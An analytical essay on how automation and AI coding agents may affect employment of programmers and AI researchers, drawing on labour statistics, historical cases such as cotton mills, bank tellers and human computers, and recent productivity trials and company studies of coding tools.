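DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that Fortran, COBOL and SQL all raised hopes that people outside the profession would take over programmers' work, and that "it never happened". DeLong is less categorical, and thinks a huge amount of what people once called programming has moved to workers nobody would call programmers. The two views are compatible if these workers mostly wrote programs that no company would have paid a professional to write.

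### Open source and the cloud

Since the 1990s developers have written less and less of their software from scratch. They rely on open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, and cloud services, which rent out computers that the provider maintains. According to DeLong, a programmer in 1995 managed memory by hand, worried about the database locking, and often looked after her own system for building and installing the program. Thirty years later, a developer assembles ready-made components for payments, identity checks, maps and messaging.

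Developers have also taken on new tasks. Many companies used to release software rarely and had little to do with it afterwards. Now they expect developers to keep it running, which means monitoring it, responding when it fails at night, and trading off reliability against speed and cost. Developers spent some of the time they saved with open source and the cloud on these tasks.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much each of these tools raised productivity. Bessen lists both alongside automated testing and newer ways of organizing teams, and measures only their combined effect.

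### Programmers and developers in the statistics

Two long series cover most of the period. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) goes back to 1950, but it combines information technologists with mathematicians and leaves out programmers, whom it groups with technicians. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) covers all computer occupations from 1970 and converts the older census figures to a single classification. The last column shows the number of people classified as "computer programmers". Its figures for 1970 and 1980 come from Critchlow and colleagues and from Leon, and the 2014 figure is calculated from Beckhusen's percentages. The others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which omits part-time and self-employed workers.

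| Year | Mathematicians and information technologists | All computer occupations | "Computer programmers" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950 | 4,000 | | |
| 1960 | 18,000 | | |
| 1970 | 157,000 | 450,000 | 176,000 |
| 1980 | 317,000 | 781,000 | 341,000 |
| 1990 | 784,000 | 1.5 million | |
| 2000 | 1.88 million | 3.4 million | 689,000 |
| 2010 | | 4.0 million | |
| 2014 | | 4.6 million | about 440,000 |
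| 2025 | | | 352,000 |

The last column looks like the collapse that people had been predicting since the 1950s, and several news outlets reported it that way in 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that programming jobs had peaked above 700,000 during the dot-com boom and had since fallen by about half. VICE blamed AI chatbots for a 27.5 percent drop in programming jobs over two years, during which the number of software developers fell by only 0.3 percent.

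Chatbots cannot have caused most of the decline since 2000. The number of full-time programmers had already dropped to 485,000 by 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT. It also rose in 2025, from 325,000 in 2024.

The official definitions suggest a better explanation. Programmers write, modify and test code from specifications that software developers or others have drawn up. Developers analyze what users need, design the software, and may write it too. So the occupation that turns other people's designs into code, much as the coding clerk did, is shrinking, while the one that includes design is growing.

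But some of the recorded change in programmer numbers may reflect new job titles rather than new work. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on Ensmenger's website, casts doubt on whether the programmer figures are accurate at all. The government used three broad categories for computing jobs in the 1970s and about a dozen by 2010, and the post suggests that some of the missing programmers "simply got recategorized". When the household survey adopted new occupational codes in January 2003, the result was a "complete break in comparability", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99*.

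Surveys also differ on who counts as a programmer today. The household survey, which relies on how people describe their own jobs, found 325,000 full-time programmers in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, which draws mainly on employers' records, lists 121,200 programming jobs for the same year. Most of the people counted as programmers in the household survey must have another title in the profile, most likely "software developer". Because the label is applied so inconsistently, a fall in the number of programmers is very weak evidence that people are doing less programming.

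### Bessen's estimate of output and productivity

Bessen avoids part of this problem by following developers, and he compares their number with the amount of software they produce. His main figures are for the United States:

- The number of software developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.
- Real software output has grown by about 9.3 percent a year.
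- Real output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Over the whole period it rose by 150 percent.

If output grew at 9.3 percent a year throughout those 22 years, it rose about sevenfold. Output per developer rose 2.5-fold, so the number of developers must have risen about 2.8-fold. Bessen argues that since employment grew through a productivity gain of 150 percent, it is hard to see why a further 50 percent from AI should reduce it. But the earlier gain took two decades, which gave customers time to find new uses for cheaper software. They might not keep up if the next 50 percent arrived in two years.

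These figures imply that there were roughly 900,000 developers in 2003, when the household survey found 492,000 full-time programmers. The combined total has since doubled, from about 1.4 million to about 2.85 million. Relabeling between the two titles cannot explain that growth, because it does not change the total. Some of the growth may have come from other titles, such as systems analyst, but Beckhusen's count of all computer occupations, which such changes affect much less, also rose by 35 percent from 2000 to 2014. Relabeling therefore probably accounts for much of the decline in programmers and a smaller part of the growth in developers.

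The productivity figures are less certain than the headcounts because they depend on prices. Economists know how much customers spend on software, and they divide it by a price index to calculate real output. If spending doubles while the price of comparable software halves, real output has quadrupled. But this year's software is rarely comparable with last year's. It has new features and fewer or sometimes more faults, and whoever compiles the index must decide how large a price change those differences amount to.

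Bessen's report does not describe the price index it uses, although it cites other research that found comparable price declines. If prices fell two percentage points a year less than the index shows, output per developer has risen by about 63 percent since 2003, rather than 150 percent. An error of the same size starting in 2022 would account for all of the recent acceleration. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive because they cover three years.

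Errors in the other direction are possible too. Open-source software and software that a company writes for its own use have no price. Much of the value of open-source software therefore never appears in sales, and statisticians usually value in-house software at what it cost to make. If a team becomes twice as productive at the same salaries, that method may record no improvement. Most of the code that AI companies write for their research is in-house software, so national statistics would be a poor measure of how coding agents affect it.

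### Did easier programming make software harder?

Zepcevski describes another way, besides growing sales, that a better tool can create work. In her account, compilers made programmers more efficient, so organizations attempted larger programs. The new languages also opened the occupation to people without a background in mathematics or physics, and the larger programs needed many of them. But a large program written by many people is harder to understand and check than a small one written by a few specialists with the same training. Programmers then needed new methods to control the complexity, and some of those methods added complexity of their own.

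With a compiler, a programmer could check that her Fortran was correct, but she no longer saw the machine code that the computer ran. A notation that computer scientists invented around 1960 to define programming languages precisely also had a drawback. It made languages easier to learn, as intended, but it made new ones so easy to define that programmers soon had a confusing number to choose from.

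IBM's System/360 shows how an idea meant to save customers work could create more work for the manufacturer's programmers. IBM announced this family of computers in 1964 and intended software for one model to run on all the others, so that customers would not have to rewrite their programs whenever they bought a bigger machine. To make that possible, IBM's programmers had to support six processor models and 44 kinds of attached equipment. The software was late and over budget, and at first it used more memory than planned, but the computers sold extremely well.

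Zepcevski's mechanism is plausible, but her most detailed example doesn't fit it. SABRE, the reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines, was one of the most complex commercial programs of its day. When coding began in earnest in 1961, Fortran was available on the team's computer, but the programmers chose assembly language. Compiled programs ran too slowly and took up too much memory, and the high-level languages of the time didn't let programmers pack several pieces of information, such as a flight, an airport and the reason for a delay, into one small unit of storage. According to Zepcevski, these objections later disappeared mostly because memory became larger and cheaper. Easier programming cannot have produced SABRE, since its programmers didn't use a high-level language. Faster computers and an airline with too many passengers to handle on paper are better explanations.

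So the tools were only one of at least two sources of complexity. Zepcevski's argument is stronger for ordinary business software, where COBOL was in daily use. She has no measurements of how much of the additional work came from each source.

### Cheaper computers and new markets

The same doubt applies to the whole history. American businesses and government agencies had installed about 1,000 electronic computer systems by early 1958, according to Paschell and Willis. By 1974, Critchlow and colleagues put the number of computers at more than 100,000. Even if nobody had improved a programming language, a hundred times as many computers would have required many more programmers. Critchlow and colleagues also found that computer jobs were spread across industries and regions much as the computers were. Leon attributed the growth of the 1970s to better, cheaper equipment, which brought in firms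 that could not afford a computer before.

Personal computers then opened a much larger market. According to Beckhusen, annual sales rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, and the internet followed.

Better tools surely contributed to the growth in the number of programmers. As hardware became cheaper, programming made up a growing share of the cost of using a computer, and without compilers many buyers could not have afforded to program their machines. But hardware and tools improved together, and no country had cheap computers without compilers, so there is no clean comparison that would isolate the effect of tools.

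Bessen's numbers can't separate the two either. Leaving wages aside, they imply a price elasticity of demand of about 2.1 if rising productivity was the only reason people bought more software. If demand would have grown by 7 percent a year anyway, for reasons such as smartphones and faster networks, the same numbers fit an elasticity of 0.5. In that case, productivity gains eliminated jobs, but the independent growth in demand created more than enough to replace them. The true elasticity is probably between these two values, but headcount alone can't show where.

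### What earlier tools left to people

Assemblers, compilers and cloud services mostly took over work that somebody had already specified. CASE tools helped with design by recording it and turning it into code, and automated tests showed that a program was failing. But people still made the design, and they usually had to find out why a test had failed and decide what to change. One computer user whom Critchlow and colleagues visited in the 1970s reported that new software reduced the time spent on routine coding and left more of the day for complex analysis. Employment could grow because each additional program needed some of that analysis, which only people could do.

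Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern to continue. They divide a developer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something a person is accountable for. AI shrinks the second part, and they think the other two will stay hard to automate however capable AI becomes. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who lifts nothing herself but has to keep control of the machine.

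Coding agents are a harder case for this argument than Fortran was, because they also debug their own code and often choose the method. No earlier tool did this, so the history cannot show what happens to employment when one does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deciding and accountability will stay with people, the old pattern could still hold. But they would need a reason specific to those tasks, because the seventy years of failed predictions were about tools that were never used for them.

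Cheaper hardware may also affect the number of programmers differently now. A company that bought a computer in 1970 needed people to program it, but an AI company that adds computing power today can use some of it to run more coding agents.

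## Occupations that grew under automation and later shrank

Employment in American cotton mills grew alongside automation for about a century and then collapsed. Employment in steel and car manufacturing followed a similar pattern, and Bessen used all three industries to work out why growth turns into decline. Software employment has grown for about seventy years, which is too short a period to rule out a similar collapse.

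### Cotton, steel and cars

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that power looms cut the labor per yard of cloth by 98 percent over the nineteenth century, yet factories employed more weavers than before. In cotton manufacturing as a whole, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans bought 100 times as much cloth, so the mills needed more people.

In the late twentieth century, productivity grew about as fast as before, but employment fell. Cotton and synthetic textile mills had about 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelmaking employment fell from 550,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, attributes 71 percent of the textile losses and 80 percent of the steel losses to productivity growing faster than demand. Trade mattered more after 1995, when imported clothing was replacing American clothing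 made from American cloth, and productivity explains only about a third of the textile losses in that period.

Bessen's explanation is that the price elasticity of demand fell as people's needs were met. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing, according to Bessen's shorter account, *Automation and jobs*. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set, then curtains and upholstery. By the mid-twentieth century most closets were full, so further price drops did little to increase sales of cloth.

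To turn this into a demand curve, Bessen ranks the uses of a product by how much people value them and assumes that people buy it for every use worth more than the price. He also assumes that the values follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Since competition makes the price fall as productivity $A$ rises, consumption per person is

$$D = \gamma\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln A-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

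Here $\gamma$ is the amount people would use if the product were free, $\mu$ sets the value of a typical use, $\sigma$ measures how widely the values vary, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Consumption plotted against the logarithm of productivity follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at $\gamma$. The elasticity is highest at the bottom of the curve and keeps falling as productivity rises.

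The first two columns of figures below are Bessen's estimates. The last two follow from his fitted curves and describe the turning point, where the elasticity reaches 1 and further productivity growth starts to reduce the labor needed per inhabitant.

| Industry | Elasticity at start | Elasticity at end | Consumption at turning point, as share of $\gamma$ | Rise in productivity from start to turning point |
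|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 24% | 9-fold |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 52% | 6-fold |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 70% | 6-fold |

Productivity growth can begin to reduce the labor used per consumer long before people have all they want of a product. When this happened with cotton cloth, Americans were using only a quarter as much per person as they eventually would. Population growth kept total employment in the industry rising for a while longer.

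The curves' very close fit to the data is weaker support than it seems, because consumption and productivity both changed smoothly for a century or more. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the analysis, the predictions for textiles and steel hardly changed. Other things that grew steadily, such as incomes, might explain part of the pattern. Prices are still the better candidate, since output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold from 1810 to 2011, while income per person rose 30-fold.

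A bigger problem for forecasting is that Bessen fitted the curves after the cycles were over. A mill owner in 1850 could not have known $\gamma$, and nobody knows it for AI research.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over much of the routine work of bank tellers, cutting the cost of a transaction from $1.07 to 27 cents. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent more time selling loans and other services.

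Economists often cite bank tellers as a case of automation preserving jobs, but new branches did not quite offset the teller jobs lost to ATMs. The available figures imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, as the economist David Autor pointed out. Over a longer period, the number of tellers grew, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

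Teller employment then fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 502,700 tellers in 2016, and its *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Branch Banking*.

In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) attributes the decline in teller jobs to mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the teller's tasks, but customers still visited branches. Banking apps gave customers little reason to visit, so the teller's remaining tasks lost their value too. The timing fits, although people had been banking online from computers for years before the iPhone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites mobile check deposits, but it expects better cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers per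 branch as well.

### Human computers and horses

"Computer" used to be a job title. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes how nearly 200 women worked as computers during the Second World War on the project that produced ENIAC, America's first electronic computer. They calculated the paths of shells, the work ENIAC was built to automate. The Mathematical Tables Project, a New Deal program, had more than 450 human computers at its height, according to the University of Pennsylvania. By the 1960s, machines did nearly all such work, The Christian Science Monitor reports.

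Demand for calculation was far from saturated and grew enormously, but human computers got none of the new work, because calculation was their entire job and machines could do all of it. Electronic computers created a new task, programming, which they could not do themselves. Programming became a large occupation, but the ENIAC project chose only six of its nearly 200 women for it.

The engineers who used the calculations fared better. Light quotes a 1942 memorandum in which the federal aeronautics agency argued that human computers were worth their salaries because they freed engineers from "calculating detail". Engineers still had to decide what needed calculating, so cheaper calculation made them more productive whether a person or a machine did it.

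Working horses had no such task to fall back on. American farms had 26,493,000 horses and mules in 1915 and about 700,000 a century later, a fall of 97 percent, according to figures from Annie Lowrey that DeLong quotes. Farms still needed things pulled and carried, but tractors and trucks did that work, along with any new work that growth created. The switch was very fast on the roads. American production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, as Bessen notes.

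### What separates the cases

| Case | Was demand largely met? | Did workers keep a useful task? | Could the machine do the new tasks too? | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers, 19th century | No | Yes, coordinating several looms | No | Rose |
| Textile workers, late 20th century | Yes | Yes | No | Fell |
| Bank tellers until 2010 | No | Yes, selling services | No | Rose |
| Bank tellers since 2010 | Customers needed branches less | Yes, but for fewer customers | Partly | Fell |
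| Human computers | No | No | No, people programmed it | Disappeared |
| Farm horses | No | Hardly any | Yes | Fell by 97% |

To avoid shrinking under automation, an occupation needs strong demand, a useful task for its workers, and machines that cannot take over new tasks as fast as growth creates them. The numbers of human computers and horses fell despite strong demand, and the number of textile workers fell even though they still had a useful task.

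### Could an AI company have enough research?

An AI company does not have to lose interest in research for saturation to cost jobs. The elasticity only has to fall below 1.

The best argument that this is a long way off is that research creates new uses for itself. Bessen's curve assumes a fixed set of uses for cloth, though Bessen (2018) acknowledges in *AI and Jobs* that AI might lead to entirely new products that meet other needs. A model that can do work its predecessor could not opens a new market, which gives the company a reason to pay for the next improvement. Competition adds to this reason because a model that was good enough last year may lose customers once a rival releases a better one, whereas a person can own enough clothes regardless of what the neighbors own.

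The best argument on the other side is that budgets are limited. When the elasticity of demand is above 1, every fall in price increases total spending, which DeLong points out cannot continue forever. If research became a thousand times cheaper and the elasticity stayed at 1.5, the company would have to spend 32 times as much on it. A sensible company also tries its most valuable research ideas first, as people did with the uses of cloth, so as research gets cheaper, the company increasingly funds less promising ideas. And if it runs out of compute for experiments, its demand for researchers may stop growing even though it would like to do more research.

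Bessen stresses that faster automation creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but also ends that phase sooner. Productivity in cotton grew by 2.9 percent a year, a rate at which a ninefold rise takes nearly 80 years. If AI made research nine times cheaper in five years, a company with a similar demand curve would reach its turning point within those five years. For employment to keep growing, new uses for research would have to appear much faster than new uses for cloth did.

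For the next few years, the first argument looks stronger to the extent that companies can keep raising money, because each is trying to stay ahead of competitors that are also improving. But human computers lost their jobs while demand for calculations was rising fast, so the question of tasks matters more.

### Could AI do the new tasks?

Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Automation nearly always left people part of the job, and that part could become more valuable. For example, as looms took over more of the weaving, weavers' skill at coordinating several looms became more important, and their wages rose sharply compared with other workers' in the late nineteenth century. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues showed that coding agents also still leave researchers part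 of the job.

Oks expects relatively little displacement while companies fit AI into existing jobs. He argues that companies have designed their procedures around human roles, so an AI system that takes over most of a role will repeatedly reach steps that need a person.

However, the census count makes jobs look safer than they were. It leaves out telegraph operators, because new technology made their service obsolete rather than automating their work. It also counts an occupation as a survivor even if most of its jobs have gone, so bank tellers would still be survivors in 2035.

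One argument that automating coding would shrink the research workforce is that earlier machines could do only what they were built to do. A loom could not coordinate other looms, and a cash machine could not win over a small business owner, so when automation increased output, the new tasks went to people. Coding agents also create new tasks, such as reading logs, checking whether an experiment ran correctly and planning the next one, but the same AI systems can attempt all of these. Each improvement in their general abilities makes them better at these tasks as well as at coding.

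If AI becomes good enough at these tasks, researchers will be in much the same position as the horses. Unlike horses, people can retrain, but retraining only helps if there is a task that AI cannot do as well for less money. Partly for this reason, Bessen limited his 2018 analysis to the following 10 or 20 years. He expected automation to be partial because the AI of the time did badly at many human tasks.

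Researchers could also lose tasks that AI never learns to do well, just as tellers lost theirs when customers stopped coming to branches. A company that has a person review every code change could keep that person until an AI reviewer is equally good. It could also reorganize the work so that agents build several versions, test them all and discard the failures, which might require no reviewer at all. Oks expects the largest job losses to come from companies organized around AI from the start, and AI companies have the expertise to try organizing this way early.

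Employment figures might give little warning of such a change. The number of bank tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, when the iPhone came out. It was already falling when Bessen made the tellers' story famous in 2015.

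## What AI coding tools have done to software output

A company that writes code faster does not automatically produce more software or need fewer people. Pass-through is the part of a gain in coding speed that leads to more finished software or a change in employment. In the largest study of companies so far, coding agents raised the amount of code by 30 percent but had no measurable effect on finished work or employment.

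Code goes through several stages before anyone can use it. A developer saves small changes, called commits, and combines them into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the main version of the program. A colleague reviews the proposal and may ask for corrections. After approval, someone merges the changes, and users receive them in a later release. Most studies of AI tools measure only the early stages.

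### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

When GitHub Copilot launched in 2022, it did little more than suggest the next lines of code as a developer typed. In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server and found that those with Copilot were 56 percent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data.

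Three companies then tested Copilot on their own developers' daily work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined the results from Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company, covering 4,867 developers. Those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

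According to MIT Sloan, newer employees with less experience benefited from Copilot. The trials compared employees with and without the tool for seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture. At the third company, some teams got it at most six weeks before others. Trials like these cannot show whether a company will employ fewer people, because both groups work for the same employer, which plans hiring for all of them together.

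### METR's trials with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues work at METR, whose measurements Fourie used to date the peak in team size. From February to June 2025 they ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Since the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, developers could not make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pieces.

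In a trial of 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the reasons were specific to experts working on large, mature projects, so the team warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The developers' own estimates were off by nearly 40 percentage points, which matters beyond this study because many reports of AI's effect on productivity rely only on what users believe.

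In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time per task, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
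| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later results fit anything from a large time saving to a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

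The trial could greatly understate the time AI saves because developers held back some tasks. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 hours with AI. A developer might have two such tasks and eight ordinary ones, which take two hours each and on which AI saves 10 percent. AI would cut her total time from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of two thirds. If she submitted only the ordinary tasks, the trial would record a saving of 10 percent.

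Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

A company whose developers need 18 percent less time could do the same work with 18 percent fewer of them, or 22 percent more work with the same number. Even a perfect version of METR's trials could not show which the company would choose, because METR fixed the list of tasks in advance to measure speed accurately.

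### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys produce much larger estimates than trials. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about their use of AI in early 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

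METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains in value of tenfold or more. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

People can judge their speedup correctly and still overestimate its value, because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI doubles her speed on pull requests, and she now writes eight in the same four hours. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so she is 33 percent more productive at that work. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so she is 50 percent more productive at the new mix of tasks. The true gain in value is between 33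 and 50 percent.

The gap widens as AI gets faster. In another of METR's examples, AI makes pull requests five times as fast, and the gain is 67 percent on the old tasks and 200 percent on the new ones, while value increases by 124 percent. Some of the extra work, such as a polished dashboard that nobody would have built if it had taken a week, may be worth very little.

Estimates based on transcripts of people's sessions with agents have the same weakness, because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use an agent. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven employees involved. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

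A company that confused speed with value would misjudge how many people it needed. If its staff worked three times as fast but produced only twice as much value, it would need half of them, not a third, to produce the same value as before. Kwa (2026), also of METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa estimates that each researcher's output had at least doubled.

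### Finished work and jobs at 700 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies whole companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code, project records, calendars and AI tool use, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

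The companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over legal approval, security checks and pilot projects. Chen and Stratton compared each company's changes after adoption with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted the tools. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tools. The results would be misleading if, for example, companies tended to buy agents just as they were planning to slow their hiring.

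Chen and Stratton estimated the effects of coding assistants, which make suggestions, separately from those of agents:

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |
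| Total employment | No significant change | No significant change; a fall above 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineering employment | No significant change | No significant change; a fall above 13.8% ruled out |

The effects on code are averages over everyone at a company, including people who rarely used the tools, so regular users probably gained more.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects marked as complete in Jira, a program companies use to manage software development. A task normally counts as complete only when the new code is in use. The count would understate output if agents had led teams to take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

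The true effect could still have been a rise in finished work of up to 12 percent. A company that got 23 percent more pull requests and 12 percent more finished work would have gained a lot, but only about half of the increase in pull requests would have carried through to finished work.

If agents had made engineers 30 percent more productive at their entire job and companies had kept their output constant, engineering employment would have fallen by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton's employment results rule out a fall that large, but not a smaller one, such as a company with 200 engineers cutting 20 of those jobs.

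The results cannot show whether cheaper software creates jobs, because the cost of finishing software had hardly fallen. Productivity in the earlier employment formula means finished software per developer. If it rose by the full 12 percent, employment would fall by about 5 percent with an elasticity of demand of 0.5 and rise by about 6 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers is too imprecise to detect a 5 percent fall.

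The comparison between companies also leaves out changes that affect the whole market. If AI lowers the price of software everywhere, customers may buy more from both early and late adopters, and the method subtracts any change the two groups share. Bessen's argument depends on this kind of market-wide response. New companies that start with agents and never hire many engineers would not show up as job losses at existing companies either.

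Companies also had little time to adjust. Claude Code, one of the tools in the data, came out in February 2025, so they had used it for at most 13 months. Many would not yet have changed their hiring plans, let alone reorganized their teams.

### The code-review bottleneck

Most of the missing output seems to be held up in code review. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Agents therefore increased both the number of pull requests and the work needed to review each one.

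A hypothetical team that spends 40 hours a week on review can merge 20 pull requests a week if each takes two hours to review. With agents, the team writes 25 a week, and each takes 2.4 hours to review, so reviewing them all would take 60 hours. If the team still spends 40 hours on review, it will merge fewer than 17 a week, down from 20.

The team can avoid this bottleneck by moving 20 hours a week from writing code to reviewing it. Review then no longer limits output, but it uses up 20 of the hours that the agents saved. Laying off engineers because they write code faster would then remove the people needed to review it.

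Automatic tests cannot yet fully replace human review. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI systems 500 real problems from open-source projects and accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code goes into such projects, to review 296 AI pull requests and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the human solutions. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

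Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions passed the tests but broke something else in the program or failed to fix the original problem.

OpenAI warns that tests are also sometimes too strict and reject valid solutions, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. That seems to have been rare here. METR gave the maintainers a sample of solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

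Each system in the METR study had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so the result does not mean that half of an agent's work is useless. The newest systems tested were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025. The maintainers' judgments show why somebody still has to review code that passes every test, and why more AI-written code means more reviewing.

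### A company that moved review to AI

Companies can also respond to the bottleneck by having people review less. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests.

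The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The remaining growth affected all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

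The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. This suggests that the increase didn't come mainly from people splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure how much the additional software was worth to customers.

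Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The company responded by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

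Nearly a third of pull requests received no human review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such figures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

This case gives mixed evidence about employment. If total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, the number of people writing code must have risen by nearly half. Some of the additional coders were probably existing staff rather than new employees, since managers who had written little code were among those whose output rose most. So far, at least, the company was clearly not using agents to get by with fewer people writing code.

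But this company handed much of its code review to machines in less than a year, and stopped requiring human review for many changes when reviewers could not keep up. The argument that jobs are safe because people must review AI's code assumes that companies will keep requiring human review.

### From commits to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work further, to the point where users can install it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. To estimate what AI added, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because a control group from the same year might have included people who were privately using AI.

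The table shows the combined effect of Copilot's original suggestions, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own:

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

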